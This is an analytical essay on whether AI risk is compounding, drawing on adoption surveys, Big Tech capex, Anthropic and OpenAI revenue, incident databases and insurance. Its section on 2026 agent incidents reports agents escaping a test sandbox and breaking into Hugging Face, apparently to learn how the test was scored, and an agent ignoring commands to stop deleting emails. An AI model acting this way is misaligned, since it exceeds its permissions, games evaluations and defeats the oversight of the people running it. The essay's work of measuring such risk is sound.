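In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. A year earlier, the figures were 31% and 9%. Daily users were 29% of all users in both years, so by this measure use did not become more intensive as the number of users grew. In the executives' survey, 35% of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

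*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures AI use by occupation and task. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the results, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations and for over 40% of job tasks. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks, so using AI has become the norm for few tasks.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. That measure counts only whether there is an effect, so gains could have grown at the firms that already reported one.

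*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of firms saw no impact from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Firms expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that 11% of America's largest listed companies had integrated AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services.

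This supports critics who expect the economy to change slowly, but profits are a poor measure of exposure to risk. A company that gives an agent access to its customer records exposes those records from the first day, even if the agent never makes the company any money.

### What an adoption rate leaves out

Adoption rates don't measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm that asks a chatbot one question every two weeks counts the same as a firm that runs a thousand agents. If the share of firms using AI grows by half in a year and the average user doubles the number of tasks it gives to AI, total use triples. Use per firm can keep doubling even after every likely adopter has adopted and the adoption rate has stopped rising. A count of adopting firms would miss the twentyfold rise in AI spending per developer that He and colleagues found at one software company.

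Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that business use of ChatGPT grew both because new firms signed up and because existing customers used it more. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which also supplied the data, but few people outside the company could measure this.

The adoption rate also doesn't measure how much AI does without a person checking it. In the Census supplement, 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help people with their tasks. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026 and found 86% using AI, up from 56% in 2024 (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Only 18% used agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). These owners chose to take a business course, so they don't represent small businesses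 in general. About 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. If they move from chatbots to agents before writing a policy, exposure will rise and safeguards will weaken with no change in the adoption rate.

The adoption rate also doesn't show how many firms depend on the same supplier. In Ramp's data for December 2025, 36.8% of businesses paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and 4.3% paid Google, though Ramp thinks it undercounts Google because many firms get its Gemini models with their office software. Nearly four-fifths of the businesses that paid for any AI therefore paid OpenAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic shares add up to more than the share of businesses that paid for any AI, so at least 7% of all businesses must have paid both.

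Suppose every supplier has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms all its customers. If one supplier serves everyone, there is a 1% chance each year that all users are harmed. If ten suppliers each serve a tenth of users and their faults are independent, the chance that at least half of users are harmed in the same year is about one in 40 million. The average number of users harmed per year is the same in both cases. Real suppliers' faults are not fully independent, because suppliers rent computers from the same few cloud companies and often build on similar software.

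## What investment and revenue show

Investment and revenue figures measure amounts, unlike adoption rates, and listed companies have to report them. The two most useful series are capital spending by companies that build data centres and revenue at companies that sell AI models.

### Capital spending since 2024

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion for the year, 77% more, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans have changed over the year.

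| Planned capex for 2026 | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

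Microsoft made the only cut in October, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. This suggests a supply shortage rather than weak demand.

In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Spending grew by roughly 64% in 2025 and would grow by 76% to 80% in 2026 under the October plans. These rates don't show a slowdown, but two years are too few to establish superexponential growth.

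Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest pays for things like warehouses.

### Four more years at 77%

Growing at 77% a year, spending doubles about every 15 months. The table continues that growth from $725 billion and compares the resulting spending with US national output. Goldman Sachs expects AI-related spending to reach an annualized $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, or nearly 4% of the US economy, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. Those figures imply a US economy of about $35 trillion, which the table assumes will grow 5% a year in cash terms.

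| Year | Capex of the four companies | Equivalent share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 10% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18% |

If current trends continued, four companies would be spending more than US GDP by 2034. The comparison with GDP only gives a sense of scale, since the companies also build abroad and most of the equipment is imported. Goldman expects AI investment to add just 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027.

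During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, railway building peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income, according to commonly cited estimates, then fell by more than half within a few years. The four companies' spending would pass that share in 2029. A rich country can evidently devote about 7% of its income to one technology for a short time, but there is little reason to expect 18%. Once the share stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

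Most forecasters expect the slowdown to begin sooner. The table draws on Fitzgerald and on four forecasts reported in the press: Moody's (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*), Goldman's (Al-Eqtisadiah, *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*), TrendForce's (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*) and JPMorgan's (Para, *Yapay zeka yatırımlarında rekor beklenti*, 2026).

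| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | Growth on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | The same four companies | about $1 trillion | about 37% |
| Moody's | Six US companies | over $1 trillion | roughly 25% |
| Goldman Sachs | Five US companies | $1.2 trillion | over 50% |
| TrendForce | Nine companies, four of them Chinese | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capex | $1.4 trillion | nearly 100% |

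Only JPMorgan expects growth above 77%, and it also expects growth to slow sharply in 2028. It projects $7 trillion of investment in data centres from 2027 to 2031. If that total covers the same spending as its $1.4 trillion for 2027, spending in the other four years would also average $1.4 trillion, no higher than in 2027. At 77% growth a year, the four companies alone would spend about $27 trillion over those five years.

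These forecasts could be too low. The companies' plans in January implied growth of about 56% for this year, and TrendForce has already raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50%. One or two more years of growth near the present rate are plausible, but four more years would be hard to reconcile with any published forecast.

### What the developers earn

Revenue has grown much faster than capex, at least at Anthropic, which published its accounts when it filed for a share offering on 26 October. The yearly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and the quarterly figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The October run rate comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

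| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold on 2023 | 3.7 months |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9-fold on 2024 | 3.4 months |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% on the previous quarter | 2.3 months |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% on the previous quarter | 5.4 months |
| October 2026 | Run rate up from $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% in a month | 5.3 months |

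US securities rules generally require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so annual figures are the most reliable. Quarterly figures can be unaudited, and a run rate is not an accounting measure. Because Anthropic was growing fast, its run rate of $71 billion at the end of September was about twice the roughly $35 billion in revenue it had booked over the previous twelve months.

Anthropic's doubling time more than doubled between the second and third quarters, then hardly changed in October. Its growth slowed once but has not continued to slow so far.

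OpenAI is private, so the public learns its figures from investors and unnamed sources. In late September, people familiar with its finances said its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. But *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that the company told investors the same month that its run rate was about $50 billion.

The lower figure fits the other evidence better. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, less per month than in the second quarter. The $70 billion figure may therefore be based on something other than recent monthly revenue.

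OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections. Two flat months don't show that the growth trend has ended, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from a single good quarter.

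The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable either. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This accounting difference is much too small to explain the gap in their losses. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic.

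### Power and chips

Companies can turn investment into computing power only if they can get electricity and chips. Connecting to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Moody's, so several American projects are trying to generate their own power. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify it.

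JPMorgan's $7 trillion would pay for 151 gigawatts of data centres, at about $46 billion per gigawatt (roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor). At that price, the extrapolated $7.1 trillion would build about 150 gigawatts in 2030 alone. Companies would have to connect about as much capacity in one year as JPMorgan expects the industry to build in five.

Memory chips may run short even sooner. Moody's reports that buyers have already reserved almost all of the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems. When supply is fixed, extra spending mostly raises prices. If companies spend 77% more and suppliers deliver 40% more hardware, the average price rises by 26% and computing power grows by 40%. Extra spending may already be raising prices in this way. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly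 more" than capacity under its long contracts.

Factories in Taiwan also make most of the world's advanced chips. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are still at an early stage. A disruption in Taiwan could therefore stop the growth in computing power, no matter how much money investors had available.

### Debt and returns

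Until recently the four big spenders could easily pay for their data centres out of profits. By Fitzgerald's count, their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Bank of America expects free cash flow of minus $163 billion for the largest cloud companies in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

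They will have to borrow the difference or sell shares. JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion this year. If the four companies' capex grew 77% next year, it would rise by about $560 billion, more than the total JPMorgan expects from those bonds. Moody's thinks that most of the large companies can take on more debt, but that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow their spending.

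Smaller companies are more exposed, and they depend on one another. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year, which is more than its current run rate. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing. Anthropic also warns that its suppliers rely on outside finance and may delay or reduce promised capacity without it, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Some of those suppliers, including Google and Broadcom, are also investing in Anthropic. A shortfall at one company could therefore reduce the others' revenue, the value of their investments and their ability to borrow.

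Whether lenders and shareholders keep funding this spending depends on the return. About 65% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending goes to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. If the same share and lifespan applied to all $730 billion of this year's capex, the equipment would lose about $79 billion of value every year. The companies would have to earn that back on top of the cost of buildings, power and staff, and next year's purchases would add to the annual loss. Goldman estimates that the five largest American spenders need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even.

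Demand is strong enough to make that conceivable. Sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, though only part of that came from AI. But investors were unconvinced. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its results because advertising sales had slowed while its spending plans had not, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

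### From dollars to danger

Investment makes AI more capable because developers need computing power to train models, which may be why people cite these sums as evidence of growing risk. Anthropic tells investors that it may fall behind without enough computing power. But investment is only a rough guide to capability. Much of the computing power serves existing customers, and JPMorgan expects most of the money raised in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028. Capability also grows roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so doubling the spending doesn't double capability or danger.

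Revenue is a better measure of exposure than spending. Companies build data centres to serve users, but a data centre exposes nobody until it is in use. Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. This nearly eightfold rise in nine months is far faster than the growth in the share of firms using AI.

Even revenue can be a misleading measure of AI use when prices change. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so use grew faster than sales. Models that firms download and run on their own machines may bring the developer no revenue. Revenue also doesn't show what the AI is used for, since a bank that pays $1 million for meeting summaries adds as much as one that pays $1 million for an agent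 that approves loans.

Investment also reflects what investors expect. In October some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The cut followed the company's disclosure of financial details, not news about its models' capabilities. A valuation is a forecast of profit, so harm to other people lowers it only if the company expects to pay for that harm or lose business over it. A company with a dangerous product can therefore be valued highly.

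### If spending fell

A fall in spending would slow progress but would not remove the AI already in use. For example, if equipment purchases have grown 77% a year and the equipment lasts six years, the stock of working equipment, valued at its purchase price, would still grow by about 20% in the year after spending suddenly halved. Companies would be retiring only the purchases of six years earlier, which were far smaller than even half of today's spending.

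If returns to computing power are logarithmic, progress from adding more of it would then continue at about a third of its old speed. Better algorithms might make overall progress somewhat faster, though finding them also takes computing power. The hazard from new models would probably grow more slowly.

Exposure could still keep rising. Companies with loans to repay would have good reason to rent out their machines cheaply, and customers who could not afford today's prices might start using them. After British railway building collapsed, trains kept running on the finished lines, and passenger numbers continued to grow.

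## Whether recorded harm is growing

The most direct test of the compounding argument is to count the harm, because spending and use can grow even if no one is hurt. But a rising total would not show whether greater hazard, wider exposure, higher severity or weaker safeguards caused the increase.

### Two databases and their definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID) started in 2020. Contributors send in news articles and other documents, and editors combine all reports about one event into a single numbered entry. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), an AIID incident is an alleged event that involved an AI system and harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment.

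The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. As OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, language models sort through news stories about AI every day. They label a story an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health
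- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Hazards made up more than a third of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted, and some of them are only warnings. In September 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a bank chief's remarks about job losses and a dispute over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin.

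The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The next edition, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. At that rate, the yearly count doubles about every 19 months. Three years of data suggest that incidents are growing exponentially at a roughly constant rate, which is much slower than the growth of AI's time horizon.

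The OECD's monthly count of incidents, which excludes hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. That average is more than ten times the AIID's monthly rate in 2025. Stanford HAI reports a survey of business leaders in which the share of organisations with any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organisations that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

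### How an event becomes an entry

For an event to reach a database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge that the event fits their definition. If half of the events that reach each of these six stages pass it, 1.6% end up in the database. If 60% pass each stage, 4.7% do, so the count triples with no additional harm.

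Media attention affects how many AI incidents are recorded. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, as saying that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater scrutiny by journalists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, points out that attention tends to grow with use, which makes incidents seem to follow use more closely than they do. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering its ordinary failures, which would make the count too low.

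The databases can also prompt news coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. An AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and within four days the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases therefore miss many technical incidents, including cases of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its users did not give it. These databases are also likely to miss slow and widely spread harms. If a faulty credit-scoring model penalises everyone in certain postcodes, there may be no single victim for a journalist to write about.

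The number of entries also depends on how much work the editors do. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next roundup covers 108, the one for February to April 2026 covers 109, and the one for May to July 2026 covers 148. The last increase is 36%, but at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search its local press for older cases. Without those 15, the increase is 22%. Only about a third of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch describe events from those three months, and nearly as many describe events from 2025.

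The OECD's monitor can list the same event twice. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to create a second entry. In September 2026 it listed two incidents, dated a day apart, that both seem to come from one Anthropic announcement about misuse of its Claude models. It can also merge unrelated events. For example, its entry on the Hugging Face breach includes a copyright lawsuit. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so differences between the periods before and after that date may partly reflect the new method.

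Reporting rules have had little effect on the public counts so far. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases contain only what people have published or volunteered. The European Union's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. If they started publishing them, the counts would jump even if AI had become no more harmful.

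Finally, incident counts don't measure severity. The AIID has one entry for scammers who tricked a couple with a fake picture of their lost puppy, and one for Discord's reported wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users.

### One question, five growth rates

Mengesha and colleagues show how much the method of counting matters. They asked how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations where people in the United States brought them up. The table compares the possible answers for 2024 and 2025.

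| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Harms in the individual cases among those entries, without duplicates | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harms described in those AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

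The very large growth in the fourth row comes mainly from two entries. One is about OpenAI's own statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so part of the apparent rise in harm reflects the company's decision to publish a statistic.

The last row comes from usage data. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied this share by the estimated number of American users of all chatbots, and then by the share of bad responses. They put the share of bad responses at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year, after OpenAI released better models.

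This is the best estimate of the trend, but its level is probably too high because OpenAI used especially challenging conversations. The estimate also counts bad responses rather than injuries, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

### Dividing harm by use

To find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, we have to divide the harm by the amount of use. The numbers here are hypothetical.

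| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | tripled |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | doubled |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 6.7 | down by a third |

Twice as many people are harmed, even though each use has become safer. The last row is relevant to someone deciding whether to use the system, and the second row is relevant to a hospital that treats the victims.

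This assumes that the database catches the same share of incidents in both years. If $q$ is that share, $E$ the number of uses and $h$ the harm per use, the recorded number is

$$R = q \times E \times h$$

With $R$ doubled and $E$ tripled, harm per use falls by a third only if $q$ stays the same. If $q$ rises by half because reporters are paying more attention, harm per use has fallen by 56%. If $q$ halves because such incidents no longer make the news, harm per use has risen by a third.

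The chatbot case resembles the hypothetical one. Relevant conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million, so the estimated share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for errors in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that the risk per conversation was growing. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

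For AI as a whole, the trend in incidents relative to use depends on how use is measured. The AIID's incident count rose 1.55-fold in 2025. The share of EU enterprises using AI rose 1.48-fold, so incidents per adopting firm hardly changed. ChatGPT's weekly users rose about 2.8-fold during the year, so incidents per user fell by nearly half. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, so incidents per dollar of that revenue would have fallen by 87%. None of these is the right denominator, because the AIID's total mixes incidents as different as those involving robotaxis, fake videos and invented legal citations.

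The OECD measures AI incidents relative to AI news coverage. At a conference in January, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI-related events in the news, and according to its website, their share of AI news has fallen. This method corrects for some of the growth in media attention, but more articles about AI companies' stock offerings would also lower the incidents' share, even if harm had not decreased.

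Separate figures for each kind of harm are more useful than a total. Booth reports that misuse by malicious actors, mainly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage while others decline.

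Some of the best data is on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of people who bookmarked eight popular software projects. They concluded that statistical models alone could not establish how risky either technology was, and that expert panels should judge the risk with the models' help.

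### The agent incidents of 2026

In the incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems without authorization. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The economic damage was minimal. Anthropic also disclosed cases of unauthorized access by agents, and another case involved the Australian Medicare portal.

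The AIID's roundup for May to July lists 11 of its 148 new entries under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety director's emails despite her commands to stop. In another, somebody reportedly tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in digital tokens. Several agent cases from late July came too late to be included.

A cluster of disclosures like this does not establish a trend. If such cases came to light once a year on average, chance would produce three or more in about one year out of twelve. Companies also run far more agents than they used to. If one test in 5,000 ends in an escape, 10,000 tests produce two escapes and 100,000 produce 20, even if the agents are no more dangerous. Once one company discloses a breach, others also have a reason to search their records for similar ones, including some that are months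 old.

The public lacks three things needed to measure a trend: the number of agent runs, a definition of an escape that stays the same every year, and equally thorough searches of the records each year.

Abraham and colleagues divide the development of a harm into six phases, beginning with "no evidenced occurrence" and "rare occurrence". The cases show that unauthorized access by agents has left the first phase. Placing it in the third, rapid expansion, would require evidence that incidents are growing faster than use.

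### Measuring the hazard directly

Controlled tests avoid most of these reporting problems because the experimenters know how many attempts there were. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests AI systems on simulated attacks on computer networks, from start to finish. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so small gains in accuracy per step can have a large effect. In a hypothetical attack of 20 independent steps, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% would raise the success rate from 12% to 82%. The hazard could therefore increase several times over before any real attack appeared in a database. For harm to occur, however, someone has to attempt a real attack and get past defenders who react.

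In a randomized biology trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on the main outcome. This is evidence against a very large effect from those models, but the trial might have missed a smaller one. For example, if AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20% in a trial with two groups of 75 people, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance about six times out of ten. The result is also weak evidence about later models, because the time horizon of the leading systems has grown more than tenfold since mid-2025.

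### Catastrophes that leave no trend

Incident counts are least informative about the catastrophes that worry Amodei and Kasirzadeh, because common, minor harms dominate the totals. Doubling the 11 entries in the AIID's group for agents and cybersecurity would have raised the database's quarterly total by only 7%.

A few years without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence about whether its probability is rising. They would be likely if the chance of a catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, and still likely if it started at 0.1% and doubled annually.

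| | Constant risk | Risk that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in year 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Chance of no catastrophe in the first 5 years | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe in year 10, if none has happened before | 0.1% | 51% |
| Chance of no catastrophe in the first 10 years | 99.0% | 28% |

Five quiet years are very weak evidence that risk is constant. Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should afterwards put the chance of constant risk at 50.7%. The two worlds become easy to tell apart from the record only once the growing risk has become extreme.

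By the same reasoning, the absence of catastrophes isn't a sign of hidden danger, because it is slightly more likely if the risk is low. Anyone who believes the risk is doubling needs other evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do and how well safeguards stop them.

Near misses are the most useful part of the incident record for this purpose, because they can reveal failed safeguards before those failures lead to disaster. We can learn more about the risk of a runaway swarm of agents from the Hugging Face breach than from a thousand deepfake scams. But learning from near misses depends on disclosure. California's law requires leading developers to report security breaches and losses of control to the state, but it doesn't require anyone to publish those reports.

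## Whether risk assessment can keep pace

The largest AI risks have caused almost no losses, so methods based on past harm have little data to work with. Organisations also assess risk by judgement, inspection and testing, and fast change affects each differently.

### What the usual methods assume

A risk matrix is a grid of probability against severity, often with five steps on each side. A risk's cell determines how urgently someone must act. The method assumes that conditions are stable enough for the risk to stay in its cell until the next review. The steps are wide, which makes this assumption easier to meet. If each step covers a tenfold range, a probability that doubles every seven months takes 23 months to cross a step, and one that doubles every four months takes 13. A yearly review would usually find the risk no more than one step from where it was.

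The matrix works worst for the most severe risks. Its highest severity level usually has no upper limit, so a loss of $1 billion and a loss of $100 billion can fall in the same cell. It also scores each risk separately, which hides the interactions Kasirzadeh describes. But a list of what could go wrong, with a person responsible for each item, is useful however fast AI advances.

Actuaries estimate future losses from the number and size of past claims. When claims have been growing, they project the growth forward, so they can price a risk that grows exponentially at a steady rate. Lawsuits about AI have not grown steadily. They rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025 and by 137% in 2025 alone, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). That implies growth of about 66% a year until 2024,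 so an insurer who projected this rate forward would have underestimated the number of lawsuits in 2025 by 30%. An insurer can survive an error of that size, but actuaries also usually assume that losses are independent of one another, which is a more serious problem.

A periodic audit compares a system with a standard at set times. It assumes the auditor knows the system and the same system is still running when people rely on the result. A company that uses an AI model over the internet may get a new version without doing anything. The controls around the model change more slowly: who can give an agent access to customer records, whether the company keeps logs, and whether anyone can switch the agent off. An audit of those controls can remain valid through several generations of models.

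ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, describes a cycle in which an organisation defines its scope, identifies and evaluates risks, treats them, and monitors the results. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, groups similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Neither prescribes yearly reviews, and both expect organisations to look again when circumstances change. But both assume that an organisation can complete the cycle before its description of the situation is out of date. If a company takes four months to map its AI tools, test them and agree on controls, those controls will be designed for the tools it had four months earlier. The cycle is still sound, and a company can run it faster for the few systems that could do the most damage.

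### Insurers as a test case

Insurance is a useful test of risk assessment because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Most policies have covered AI losses only because nothing excluded them, which is known as silent coverage. The broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk is still covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

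Insurers are now preparing to withdraw some of that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third applies to products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer W. R. Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance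 When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

Insurers may not use the exclusions available to them. AIG told a state regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked permission to use, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Other insurers are selling AI cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The biggest AI developers want billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one specialist insurer says nobody offers that much.

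Growth is part of insurers' explanation. AIG told the regulator that the potential for claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", and people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that claims against AI companies could outgrow their cover. But insurers can raise prices at each renewal, so steady growth alone wouldn't make AI uninsurable.

Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks the insurance industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not the correlated losses from thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one faulty model. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that even within a single firm, an AI system may repeat the same mistake across all the firm's customers before anyone notices.

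Suppose an insurer has $n$ customers, each with a chance $p$ of making a claim in a given year, and that the correlation between any two customers' claims is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the number of claims, a measure of how far a typical year departs from the average, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. The average yearly cost is $100 million in every row.

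| Correlation between claims | Standard deviation of yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $315 million |
| 1 | $995 million |

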